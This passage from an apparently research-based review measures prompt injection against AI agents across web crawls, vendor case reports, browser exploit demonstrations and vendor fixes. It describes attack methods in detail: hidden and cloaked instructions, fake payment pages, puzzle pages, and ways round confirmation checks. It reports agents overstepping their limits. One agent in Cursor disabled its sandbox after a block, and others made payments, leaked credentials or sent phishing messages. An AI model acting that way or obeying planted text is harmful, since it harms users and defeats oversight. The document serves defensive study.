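Besides the 7,887 instances in headers, Khodayari and colleagues found 4,608 in ordinary HTML elements, 1,996 in structured data (machine-readable summaries that sites write mainly for search engines), 675 in code comments and 221 in page metadata. Most of the header instances used one of two made-up header names, X-AI and X-LLM, so people seem to be settling on conventions for addressing models in headers.

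The researchers loaded the pages in a browser in January 2026 to see how much of the text in HTML elements people could read. Of the 4,608 instances, 236 were visible, 2,703 were hidden, and most of the rest had disappeared. The study puts the hidden share at 87% when it includes text in headers, comments and other places that browsers never display.

Some of that text is not completely hidden. The researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background fell below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. Mid-grey text on white can fail that test and still be readable. Hiding text is also weak evidence of bad intent, because an owner who wants to address only machines has no reason to show the message to people.

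About two thirds of the archived pages already had an instruction a year before the October 2025 crawl, rising to 77.3% six months before and 93.1% three months before. About a third of these pages gained their instruction during that year, but the total may not have grown, since other pages may have lost theirs.

### Do models obey what is out there?

For their summarising test, Khodayari and colleagues randomly selected 100 distinct instructions and a page containing each one. They gave each page to 13 models in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. They read every answer and counted an attack as successful when the model followed the planted instruction instead of summarising.

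The snapshot in the table is a structured outline of the rendered page, and the raw response is everything the server sent, including headers. The last column excludes runs that ended in an error.

| Form of the page | Followed the instruction | Ended in an error | Followed, without error runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
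| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Removing the errors, which came mainly from overlong inputs, barely changes the results, so the advantage of keeping the markup seems mostly real. The correction is rough, though, because small models produced errors more often than the others and were also the most likely to follow injected instructions.

The three smallest models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed 4.2% of the instructions overall and 8.0% on plain text. Large open models followed 1.2% and medium-sized models 0.6%. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, also followed 0.6%, and they pointed out the planted instruction in a quarter of their runs, more often than any other group. In six runs, a model warned about the text but obeyed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

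Across all runs, the instructions worked 81 times, or 1.6%. The researchers gave each distinct wording equal weight, although the most common template has 3,504 instances on the web and many others appear once, so this rate is not the share of the web's planted instructions that would work. Some instructions also had little to act on in the test task. For example, an instruction for hiring software to favour a candidate may do nothing when the model only has to summarise a page.

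More importantly, the models had no tools and could only write, so the test measured whether planted text changed an answer, not whether an agent would go on to click a link, send a message or make a payment. The researchers say that an agent with a longer task might be either more susceptible or less. The low rate is mildly reassuring about today's crude instructions when the target is a summariser, but it is much weaker evidence about a skilled attacker writing for a particular agent.

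### Google's scan

*AI threats in the wild*, published by Google in April 2026, describes a search of the same archive, using monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Google also began by searching for common phrases. It then used its Gemini model to assess the intent of each match and whether the text looked out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results. Gemini could take into account context that a phrase list ignores, but it was applied only to pages that the phrase list had already matched.

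Google's results resemble those of Khodayari and colleagues. Many instructions were pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone. Some were meant to help readers by adding context to AI summaries, and others tried to promote a business or keep agents away. One site lured agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data, and several sites with commands that would delete the user's files. Google thought these were mostly the work of individual site authors running experiments or playing pranks.

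Researchers had published much better data-theft prompts in 2025, but Google did not find significant numbers of them in use. The promotional text was sometimes more polished, and one example looked like the output of an automated marketing tool. Businesses have a clear way to profit from a recommendation, which may explain the extra polish.

Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also did not say whether it counted pages or sites, which matters because Khodayari and colleagues found that a single host can add thousands of instances. The rise fits Google's view that interest in these attacks is growing, but two measurements three months apart are weak evidence of a trend.

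The security company Forcepoint published its own search in the same week. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint found a few attempts at financial fraud, but neither company saw a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint took the reuse of templates across domains as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found plenty of reuse, but say that their data does not show coordination. Reuse alone is weak evidence of coordination, because people copy lines from one another and one owner can run many domains.

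### Scans later in 2026

Two later scans looked at places where site owners write for machines. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) searched the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of the September 2026 crawl. In this sample, 7,959 sites sent a header aimed at AI systems. Almost all of these headers point to another resource, such as a file written for language models. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those sent pranks. Andrews works for Signals Corps, a company that sells security software for AI agents and has no obvious reason to understate the threat.

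Andrews also tested three Claude models in Claude Code with planted headers. By default, the models detected the headers but did not act on them. When the user's prompt told them to follow the site's directions, they acted on the headers in seven of nine runs. The test is small, but it illustrates how an innocent user request can lead a model to act on a site's instructions when it otherwise would not.

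Many of the headers Andrews found point to llms.txt, a file where a site can give language models a summary of itself and a list of useful pages. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) searched 584,107 of these files for phrases that suggest prompt injection and graded the matches by severity. Ten received the top grade, but six of those proved on reading to be false alarms, including an engineer's blog about how language models work. The four genuine ones were a security researcher's labelled trap, a joke about crawler logs, a request to become a catgirl, and an order to bark like a dog and fetch another file.

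Common Crawl found 102 files with a lower grade of injection, promotional instructions such as always recommending the company's product or never mentioning competitors. These are more relevant to someone using an agent to shop. Another 3,793 files contained mild steering, such as asking the model to focus on certain pages. The same files therefore contain four injections, about a hundred or nearly 4,000, depending on how broadly "injection" is defined. Such differences in definition may explain some of the disagreement between scans.

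Both scans cover channels that a site's operator controls, so they provide no evidence about comments or reviews. Google said in April that it would study social media separately, but it does not appear to have published that study by early December 2026.

### What a crawl cannot see

Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. They searched for English phrases, so they missed instructions in other languages, disguised text and new wordings. That could leave out a lot, since over a quarter of the llms.txt files that Common Crawl examined were not in English. The search also covered only text, so it could not find instructions inside images, which an agent working from screenshots might read.

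Longer phrase lists help only up to a point, because they also produce more false matches. When Common Crawl searched the llms.txt files for gambling spam, the word "slot" also matched references to appointment times, a football manager and a Danish castle. Tightening the list cut the apparent rate of gambling content by more than half.

Phrase lists can't detect cloaked injections, because the crawler never receives the hostile page. On a test website, Kang and colleagues recorded request timing, connection details and on-page behaviour for six agent frameworks, ordinary crawlers and people. A classifier using all of these features distinguished the three groups with 100% accuracy. An attacker with a similar classifier could show Common Crawl a harmless page every time, though results from one test site may not carry over fully to the open web.

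Cruder versions might still show up in a crawl. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. If such a site served special text to every AI bot, the crawler would probably receive it, but it would miss text meant only for a particular browser agent.

Common Crawl also skips pages behind a login and sites that ask not to be crawled. Google notes that this excludes most of LinkedIn, Facebook and X, where nearly everything is user-generated content. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that between 16.7% and 23.4% of the URLs retrieved by three research agents came from large user-generated platforms. Reddit accounted for more than half of these, and Facebook for as much as 18.1%. The 1.8% share of comments among the instructions in the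 crawl is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will encounter a hostile comment.

Some evidence suggests that injections are far more common on certain platforms than on the open web. Keane (2026), in *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, classified about 10% of 137,014 items from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as injections. This figure is uncertain because one very active account skewed the results and the study is a student paper that relies on its own classifier.

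Better evidence comes from job applications, which are private and so never appear in web crawls. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) examined 196,682 résumés and flagged 2,030, about 1%, as containing hidden instructions. In a validation test, 86.1% of the résumés the detector flagged were true cases. Even so, the paper reports its estimate as a lower bound, because the detector also misses some cases.

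That rate is more than a thousand times the share of pages with instructions in the October 2025 crawl. Khodayari and colleagues found only 48 instances of instructions on the open web that promote a job candidate. A résumé is contributed text, like a review, but hiring software is not a web agent, so the rate may not apply to other settings. Still, an applicant can expect software to read the résumé and could get a job if it follows the instructions, while the author of an ordinary web page can only guess which agents will visit and what their tasks will be.

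## Reported cases: hostile sites online and attacks shown on released browsers

A count of planted instructions doesn't show what any one of them would do to an agent that read it. Security companies have examined a few dozen cases more closely. Some are hostile pages that the companies found online, which is evidence that somebody is attempting these attacks. The others are attacks that researchers built and ran on released browsers, which is evidence that an attack can work, but hardly any case is evidence of both.

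### A scam advertisement aimed at automated reviewers

In March 2026 Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attacker-owned page selling "military" glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained 24 prompts aimed at software that checks advertisements for fraud. The attacker used them to claim that a compliance team had already cleared the ad and to ask the model to approve it.

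The attacker delivered much the same message in many forms. Style rules shrank some copies to nothing, pushed others off the screen or matched their colour to the background. The attacker also encoded the message, repeated it in several languages, and used a script to add more copies after the page had loaded. An attacker who doesn't know how a reviewing system converts pages has good reason to try many techniques, because only one copy has to get through. But a page with 24 prompts is easy to flag. The attacker had labelled the techniques in the code as numbered layers, perhaps while working through a list of published tricks.

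Advertisers submit their pages for review, so this attacker did not need to lure an agent to the page. If the platform uses a language model as a reviewer, the model is almost certain to read it. A shopper who sees the approved ad could then lose money, even if they have never used an agent.

Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against an ad checker in real use. The page is good evidence that a scammer thought the trick worth trying, but it doesn't show whether the trick worked.

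### Ranking attackers by what they want

Unit 42 published twelve more cases and ranked the attackers' aims by the harm they would do if they succeeded.

| Severity | Typical aims | An example found online |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Nonsense output, very long answers, protection from scraping | A blog post with a hidden request to print "cabbage" five million times |
| Medium | Biased hiring or reviews, refusal to process a page | A spa's website with hidden orders to write only praise |
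| High | Approval of scams, promotion of phishing sites, unauthorised payments | A shop page with hidden orders to buy running shoes |
| Critical | Deleted data, leaked secrets, crashed servers | A hidden comment telling the agent to delete its database |

The ranking is based on intent because defenders can seldom see which prompts succeed, so it reflects what the attacker was trying to do more than how dangerous the prompt is. A one-line comment about deleting a database ranks above a polished payment scam, though the scam seems far more likely to cost somebody money. One of the "critical" pages combines destructive commands with a demand to stop scraping the site, so whoever wrote it may be an annoyed site owner, like many of those in the crawl by Khodayari and colleagues.

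Requests for irrelevant output made up 28.6% of Unit 42's detections, data destruction 14.2% and unauthorised transactions 6.2%. Attempts to get forbidden content approved made up 9.5% in Unit 42's text but 5.5% in its chart. The 9.5% figure is probably right, because the shares add up to nearly 100% only if it is used.

Only about 1% of instances in the crawl by Khodayari and colleagues contained destructive commands. The two studies classify text differently, and a security company's monitoring probably picks up more suspicious pages than a general crawl does. Unit 42 gives no totals, so its percentages show the mix of attacks it detected, not how common each type is.

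Unit 42 attributes the prompts to malicious websites, but several are on personal blogs and portfolios. A simple phrase search would also flag Unit 42's report, because it opens with a request that AI agents not follow the commands it quotes.

### A three-dollar key and a false DeBank

Two campaigns that the security company Zscaler described in July 2026 look more like organised crime. Both use attacker-owned sites, and in both the attacker worked to bring visitors to the site as well as writing the hidden text. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* first describes a fake documentation site for a Python library. The attacker had filled the site with keywords so that it would rank highly when people or agents searched for help installing the library.

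An agent that opens the site reads that the library needs a licence key, which costs $3. The attacker put this claim in text positioned off the screen and again in the page's structured data. The page has a link for paying by card and code for sending about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a fixed wallet. Anyone who pays in ether gets a fake key.

The off-screen text is an instruction, but the licence requirement is false data. Human visitors see the same payment options on the page. An agent could therefore lose its user's money by acting on the documentation, without following any hidden command. The low price probably helps the attack, since $3 looks like a routine expense and could fall below a spending limit.

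Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, gave it the job of helping developers, and ran it with 26 language models. The four that paid were Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision, both from 2024, and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test ran in a sandbox with no real money. Zscaler reports only one outcome per model, so the result can't show how often a given model would pay. Zscaler also set no spending limit, to measure the most an attacker could gain.

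The other campaign uses a lookalike address to imitate DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site contains hidden instructions for models to rank it first for searches such as how to log in to DeBank, and to avoid mentioning the word in its address that might give it away. Zscaler removed the payment tool and asked the 26 models which sites they could trust.

When the context included the real DeBank site, every model rejected the fake. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources without the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. Zscaler counts these as two failures among 26 models, but each occurred in a different test. Giving the agent the genuine address seems to be an effective and very easy defence against this kind of lookalike, although it doesn't help a user who has asked the agent to find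 the address.

Zscaler traced the fake documentation to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linking to a similar site. The lures include tools for restaurant bookings, visa applications and sneaker releases. One of the sites is the running-shoe page that Unit 42 reported in March, so the two companies were partly describing the same operation.

### Ten more payloads and no confirmed victim

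Forcepoint published ten examples from its own search in April 2026. They also overlap with the other reports. For example, a comment telling agents to send $5,000 through PayPal is on a site that Unit 42 also lists. As described in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, five of the ten aim only for strange output, a refusal to answer or publicity for the site. In one of these, the site's owner wants to be credited by name in every summary and wants the word "cows" inserted repeatedly.

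The other five look more serious. They involve an API key (a password that lets one program use another), an administrator's page, a command to delete files, the $5,000 payment and a request for donations. But the text about the API key also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so this may be a puzzle whose author wanted to stop people solving it with AI. Sewani takes the exact sum and step-by-step directions in the PayPal comment as signs that it was ready for use in an attack. They would fit a prank equally well, and Google attributed most of the destructive or data-stealing text in its own scan to pranks and experiments.

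The only agents publicly known to have paid one of these sites are Zscaler's own, in the sandbox. The wallet on the fake documentation site had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the site asks for, and Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier attacks. Even so, the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that the two campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler may have encouraged this misreading by describing its test results as "measurable real-world impact".

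The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that there are none. A $3 charge for a software licence is easy to overlook, and a user who gets a biased recommendation has no reason to report it. Hidden or cloaked text would also be hard for a user to trace afterwards.

In October 2026 the company Forever Security reported an attempted attack on a real customer, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. Forever found a file of instructions for coding agents in the customer's downloads folder. The attacker had disguised the file as engineering notes. An agent that followed it would have installed a malicious package and sent out session tokens, which let an attacker use accounts without a password. Forever stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage.

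Forever reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, so there is evidence of both a real attempt and a method that works. Forever assumes that a browser downloaded the file from a website that was probably compromised, but could not confirm this, so the case can't count as a documented example of a compromised source.

### Comments that took over a browser

To demonstrate attacks on products, researchers choose a released browser, sign in to test accounts and look for content that will make the agent misbehave. An early example came in August 2025 from Brave, a browser company that was building its own agent. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe how they attacked Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. They posted a comment on Reddit, an attacker-influenced source, and hid the instructions behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text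 until a reader clicks on it.

The user in the demonstration asked only for a summary of the page. Comet read the comment, opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address. It then requested a one-time login code, found the code in the user's Gmail and posted the address and code as a reply on Reddit. The attacker could use these to take over the Perplexity account. The attacker needed no server because the injected instructions and the stolen data were both posted on Reddit.

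The *same-origin policy*, the browser rule that stops one site from reading another, gave no protection here because the agent was acting as the logged-in user.

A year later, Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* described a similar attack on ChatGPT Atlas, an OpenAI browser that the security company Zenity called the most hardened it had tested. The researchers planted a comment under a popular post on X. When the user asked Atlas to sign up for the newsletter mentioned in the thread, the comment directed it to a site the researchers had built. The sign-up process there included tasks in what was supposedly a mock version of WhatsApp but was actually the real one, and Atlas sent a phishing message to all of the user's contacts.

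The researchers had to get past four checks to do this. Atlas looked for hostile pages and for injected instructions, but it examined one screenful at a time and was weaker in languages other than English. It also assessed whether the user really wanted to act on a sensitive site, and its system prompt required confirmation before it sent a message. The researchers got past the last two checks by making the action look like part of the user's request and by supplying the user's consent in advance.

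In another attack that started the same way, Atlas filled a basket on Amazon and changed the delivery address. A limit in its code kept it from pressing the final purchase button, and the researchers could not get past this limit in a couple of days of trying. They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did.

The attacks on Atlas combine an attacker-influenced source with an attacker-owned one. A comment brings visitors to the attacker's site, where the persuasion happens. The comment has to do much less than in the attack on Comet. It only has to get the agent to open a link, a normal step when someone wants to join a newsletter, so a moderator may find nothing obviously hostile in it.

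### Attacks from the attacker's own page

LayerX, another browser security company, demonstrated an attack that needs only an attacker-owned page. It reported the problem to most vendors in October 2025 and published its results in June 2026. In the attack, the user asks the agent to solve a puzzle on the page. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, until the agent acts as if the usual rules don't apply. The last step sends the agent to an address that redirects to the user's work repository on GitHub, where the agent copies login credentials and sends them to the attacker.

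The attack worked on all six products LayerX tested: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude's extension for Chrome. The credentials were in a plain text file that LayerX had placed in a test repository. The demonstration's main weakness is that the user must first visit a stranger's page and ask the agent to play a game there, which is less natural than asking for a summary of a Reddit thread.

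Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes an October 2026 case involving Cursor, a coding tool with a built-in browser. Forever Security built a page with a harmless-looking setup button and hid a command for the agent behind it. The agent asked for permission to run it, and the developer agreed by pressing Enter. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, but the agent disabled the sandbox and tried again, without any instruction on the page to do so. The test command only opened the Calculator app, but an attacker could have launched any program with the developer's privileges.

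Forever's research also found flaws in four other coding tools, using different methods. In three of them, a malicious local file could read the rest of the disk once the developer clicked on it, and in GitHub Copilot a page could display a false address. These are flaws in how the tools restrict pages, and an attacker can exploit them without steering the model.

### Links, inboxes, embedded pages and extensions

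Some demonstrations do not fit well into the three source types. In HashJack, the attacker controls only the link and puts the instruction after the # sign, leaving the legitimate site unaltered. Simonovich tried six versions of the attack on demonstration sites. In each, the user opens the link and asks the browser's assistant an ordinary question, such as one about a bank's services.

In all three vulnerable browsers, the assistant's answer could include a fake support number, false financial news or a wrong dose of medicine. Microsoft's Edge asked for confirmation before opening a planted link, and Google's Chrome often turned such links into searches. Comet could act without being told to, and when the user asked about a loan, it sent account details to the attacker's server in the background. The injected text had much the same effect on each model, but only in Comet could it lead directly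 to data theft. The attack did not work on Atlas or Claude's Chrome extension.

Email resembles an attacker-influenced source because anyone can write to an inbox, though it is not strictly web content. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* (August 2026) describes an attack by Zenity on Claude's Chrome extension. The user asked for a summary of recent emails, one of which contained invisible instructions. The agent then ran the attacker's code in the user's logged-in session, and the code copied the inbox and shared every file in the user's Google Drive. The researchers also took over accounts on Slack and X by having the agent collect verification codes from Gmail. According to Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, the attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting.

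Zenity attacked Comet through a calendar invitation that looked like a normal meeting request. When the user asked the agent to accept it, hidden instructions sent the agent to an attacker-owned site. The agent then read local files or used the user's unlocked password manager to take over the account that held the saved passwords. The attacks on Atlas had the same two stages. Other Zenity researchers planted false entries in the browser's history, which agents later treated as facts about the user. This makes the history a compromised source, even if none of the pages the agent visits afterwards are malicious.

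Web pages can also contain other web pages, as when a site displays an advertisement in a frame. Researchers at the University of Washington studied seven agentic browsers and presented the results in April 2026. They demonstrated an attack on Atlas in which one site took information from another site on the same page. In an example from their paper, a user asks for a summary of a safe page, and a hostile page embedded in it contains instructions for the agent to paste the summary into a form that submits automatically. The researchers found the conditions for similar attacks in Chrome with Gemini, Claude's Chrome extension and Comet. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer, and Firefox's AI Mode was both the least risky and the least capable.

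Other recent attacks start from software on the user's own machine. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the company Manifold Security got Claude's Chrome extension to read Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar by using another extension to fake the user's click. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026), from September, describes BragJack, an attack that also relies on a malicious extension and could affect agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude's extension. The user has to install such an extension first, so moderating comments or blocking hostile sites would not prevent these attacks.

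### How often would this happen?

One successful run shows that an attack is possible, but it is very weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed against ordinary users, because the researchers set up the conditions it needs. They choose what the user asks, make sure the agent reads the planted text, and log the browser in to the accounts they want to reach. In the earlier formula, they have set exposure to 1 and given the agent the powers it needs to cause harm.

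The researchers also keep adjusting the attack until it works. Zenity Labs rebuilt its site after Atlas identified a simpler version as a hacking demonstration. LayerX reports six successes on six products but doesn't say how many attempts it made. Help Net Security notes that the attack on Cursor depends on the model and doesn't succeed every time. A criminal can make the same kind of adjustments, so the effort is realistic, but a video of the final run doesn't show how often the attack works.

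Failed attacks are rarely reported, which adds a further bias. Simonovich is unusual in naming two products that resisted. Most of these researchers also work for companies that sell protection against such attacks, and Brave competes with the browser it tested. These biases are a reason to be careful about claims that the attacks are widespread, but not to doubt that they worked, especially as several vendors confirmed them.

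### How the vendors responded

Most of the vendor responses below come from the researchers' own accounts. Mascellino (2026) had contacted the vendors about LayerX's findings, but *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* included no replies from them.

| Attack | Product | Reported | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comment | Comet | July 2025 | Fixed twice, but still not fully |
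| HashJack | Gemini in Chrome | August 2025 | Declined as intended behaviour |
| HashJack | Copilot in Edge | August 2025 | Fixed by late October |
| HashJack | Comet | July 2025 | Closed, reopened, then fixed in November |
| Puzzle page | Atlas | October 2025 | Fixed |
| Puzzle page | Comet | October 2025 | Closed without action |
| Puzzle page | Fellou, Genspark, Sigma | October 2025 | No reply |
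| Puzzle page | Claude's Chrome extension | January 2026 | Attempted fix failed |
| Email | Claude's Chrome extension | December 2025 and January 2026 | Classed as "informative" |
| X comment | Atlas | January 2026 | Acknowledged in February, no patch |
| Setup button | Cursor | September 2026 | Fixed in three weeks, with no reply |

Vendors disagree about what counts as a security flaw. Google gave HashJack a low severity rating and chose not to fix it. Perplexity's bug-reporting service first closed the same finding because it saw no security impact, but the company later rated it critical. The ratings probably differ partly because the products have different capabilities, since only Perplexity's Comet browser sent data out unprompted. The University of Washington team had good discussions with Google, Microsoft and Brave, but Perplexity and OpenAI declined its report and Anthropic did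 not respond. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) demonstrates data theft but does not name the browsers because their vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so users can't tell whether theirs is among them.

Reported fixes also varied in how much they covered. Microsoft said it had dealt with similar variants of HashJack as well as the reported one. Perplexity patched the Reddit attack within two days, but the researchers found the patch incomplete the next day. They thought a later patch had worked, but found after publication that it was incomplete too. After the calendar attack, Perplexity blocked the agent's access to local files, and Zenity bypassed the block twice by writing the file's address in a different form.

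OpenAI never patched the attacks on Atlas. Zenity Labs did not blame OpenAI for this, arguing that the product's whole purpose is to read content and act on it, so there is no single faulty line of code to fix. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI was closing Atlas on 9 August 2026, the same month the attacks became public. The other four browsers in Zenity's research remained available.

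## Breached sites and data sources: what is documented

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of an intruder breaking into a legitimate site and planting instructions for AI agents. In the reported cases, attackers built their own pages or posted on other people's by permitted means. Web scans may have picked up a few break-ins of this kind, but they can't show whether an intruder or the site's owner wrote the text. Criminals do break into legitimate sites in large numbers, mostly to attack human visitors.

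### How an honest source comes to carry an attacker's text

Many break-ins start with the software that runs the site. WordPress runs a large share of the world's websites, and owners extend it with plugins and themes that other people write. The clean-up guide from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) lists stolen administrator passwords and flaws in plugins and themes as common ways attackers get in. It also lists abandoned plugins, because someone who takes one over can send new code to every site that still uses it. A flaw in WordPress itself exposes more sites at once. Mishcon de Reya's *Critical WordPress vulnerabilities drive active global exploitation* describes attackers exploiting such flaws soon after sample attack code became public.

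An intruder can also alter a third-party script or price feed that a site loads, without changing the site itself. Attackers don't need to break in when a company's documentation tells readers to install a software package or visit a domain that nobody has registered, perhaps because of a typing error or a lapsed renewal. Whoever registers the name controls what readers get. The Israeli startup Pandex looked for such names in llms.txt files, which companies write for language models. According to Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026), Pandex scanned 6,214 domains of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 120 sites where a file pointed to at least one unregistered package or domain.

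The researchers registered a handful of these names and put harmless code there that contacted their server when it ran. Within an hour the code had run at a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more contacts followed. According to records of what had started each installation, coding agents were involved, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

Pandex also tested individual models by asking them to build and run a project using a vendor's documentation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Luna and Sol ran the planted code at least 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort ran it 30% of the time. The request contained no injection and the vendor had written its instructions in good faith, so an agent could detect all hostile text and still install the package.

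Placeholder addresses carry a similar risk. Programmers have long used third-party.com in examples to stand for an outside service, and the address appears in more than 1,700 public code repositories, including instruction files for AI agents. Unlike example.com, it is an ordinary domain that anyone can own. The Russian magazine Хакер (2026) reports that the domain has shown Windows users a page designed to get them to install malware since at least June. Nobody has established when or how control of the domain changed, and there are no known infections through the documentation links.

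### The closest cases to a breach aimed at agents

One of the names that Pandex found already belonged to an attacker. Clerk, a company that provides login software, had published a file with instructions for language models to run a package that did not exist on npm, the public library of JavaScript code. According to Хакер's *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026), an unknown person registered the name and put malware there. Clerk fixed the problem after Pandex warned it, and said that agents using a program of the same name from Clerk's own plugin were safe, but that others could have installed the malware. Clerk had written the instruction in good faith, and the attacker only took over the package name in it.

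Forever Security found an instruction file in a customer's downloads folder. The text was certainly hostile and aimed at Codex, but Forever is only guessing that it came from a breached website. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that, in Forever's tests, Codex followed the file in more than 90% of attempts when the user opened Codex in that folder and had worked there before. For Claude Code, Forever had to write a different file, which sent the agent's traffic to another server and worked about half the time. A website can save a file to the downloads folder without the user's approval, so the route Forever suspects is feasible.

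The one direct report of agent instructions reaching an honest site through altered software is *The prompt injection hidden in my client's site*, a post on the community platform Skool. In it, someone auditing a client's website describes two injections in script comments loaded by an outdated plugin. One tried to load a list of unauthorised tools, and the other included an order to keep the instruction secret from the user, but both failed. This is one person's unverified account, and even if it is accurate, the plugin's own developer could have written the text.

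The evidence is better for planted false data. In December 2025 the security company Aurascape reported that an AI assistant gave the number of a scam call centre when asked for the official Emirates reservations number. Scammers had placed such numbers on compromised government and university sites, in short questions and answers that a model can easily quote. They had also put them in YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews, so it is hard to tell how much the breached sites contributed. Aurascape says this was not prompt injection.

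Other researchers have found much the same material. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes scam PDFs on 14 websites that were probably compromised, again including local government and university pages. The scammers chose these domains because search engines rank them highly. ZeroFox, another security company, reproduced the effect on AI answers with several phone numbers and brands. A PDF on a university's domain doesn't prove a break-in, because some sites let the public upload files. Still, these campaigns are decent evidence that criminals already use trusted domains to influence what AI systems tell people.

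### Hijacked sites that attack people

Rapid7's *When Trusted Websites Turn Malicious* (2026) documents a much larger set of break-ins. The security company found more than 250 infected WordPress sites in at least 12 countries. The sites included regional news outlets, local businesses and the official page of a candidate for the US Senate. They showed visitors a fake human-verification check that told them to paste a command into Windows. The command installed malware that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Security researchers call this trick ClickFix.

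Rapid7 could not confirm how the attacker got in. Nearly all of the sites had a public administrator login page, but a check of some of them found no shared plugin flaw. The scale suggests that the attacker had automated most of the work. In September 2026, six months after Rapid7's report, the NCSC was still warning about this type of attack through WordPress sites (*Compromised Websites Serving ClickFix Pages*, 2026).

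An intruder who can add a fake security check to a web page can also add instructions for AI agents. Trend Micro's *KongTuke ClickFix Abuse of Compromised WordPress Sites* describes a script that inserts whatever an outside server returns, so the attacker could replace the malware prompts shown to visitors with instructions for agents without breaking in again. Neither company studied agents, so it is an inference that criminals will use compromised sites this way and that agents will obey the text.

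The scripts would also need changes. One version that Rapid7 analysed does nothing if the visitor's software identifies itself as a crawler or a common download tool, so it would skip many simple web fetchers. Tools that read a page's code without running its scripts would also miss the added content. An agent that controls an ordinary browser would probably see the fake check, but could act on it only if it could also run commands on the computer.

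Two flaws in PHP, together called PHP2Shell, raised fears in October 2026 of break-ins on a far larger scale. PHP is the programming language behind WordPress and an estimated 70% of websites, and the flaws could let an outsider take over a server. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the situation on 26 October, five days after the fix. One group of decoy servers and sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts. A researcher had captured 35 successful attempts, but on decoys set up to make the attack easy. No breach of a real organisation had been confirmed.

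TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) reports that within days, attackers combined one of the flaws with another in Linux to breach 25 servers, mostly through outdated firewalls. They then moved into internal networks. There is no report that they altered web pages, but the potential for that remains large. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) cites a count of 32.5 million PHP services still on vulnerable versions about a week after the fix. The count relies on the version numbers that servers report, so it may include servers that have the fix but still report an old version.

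### Altering an agent's stored plan

A data source can also be part of the agent itself. Many agents save notes, past conversations or a plan of the task, and later treat this material as their own. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an attacker can write there. They describe the agent's context at step $t$ as

$$c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)$$

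where $p_t$ is the user's prompts, $d_t$ is outside data such as web pages, $k$ is fixed knowledge and $h_t$ is the stored history. Ordinary indirect prompt injection adds text to $d_t$, and memory injection adds it to $h_t$. Some agents also keep a plan $P$, and *plan injection* adds steps to that. The attacker in the study could change only the stored material. The user's request, the web pages and the system prompt stayed as they were.

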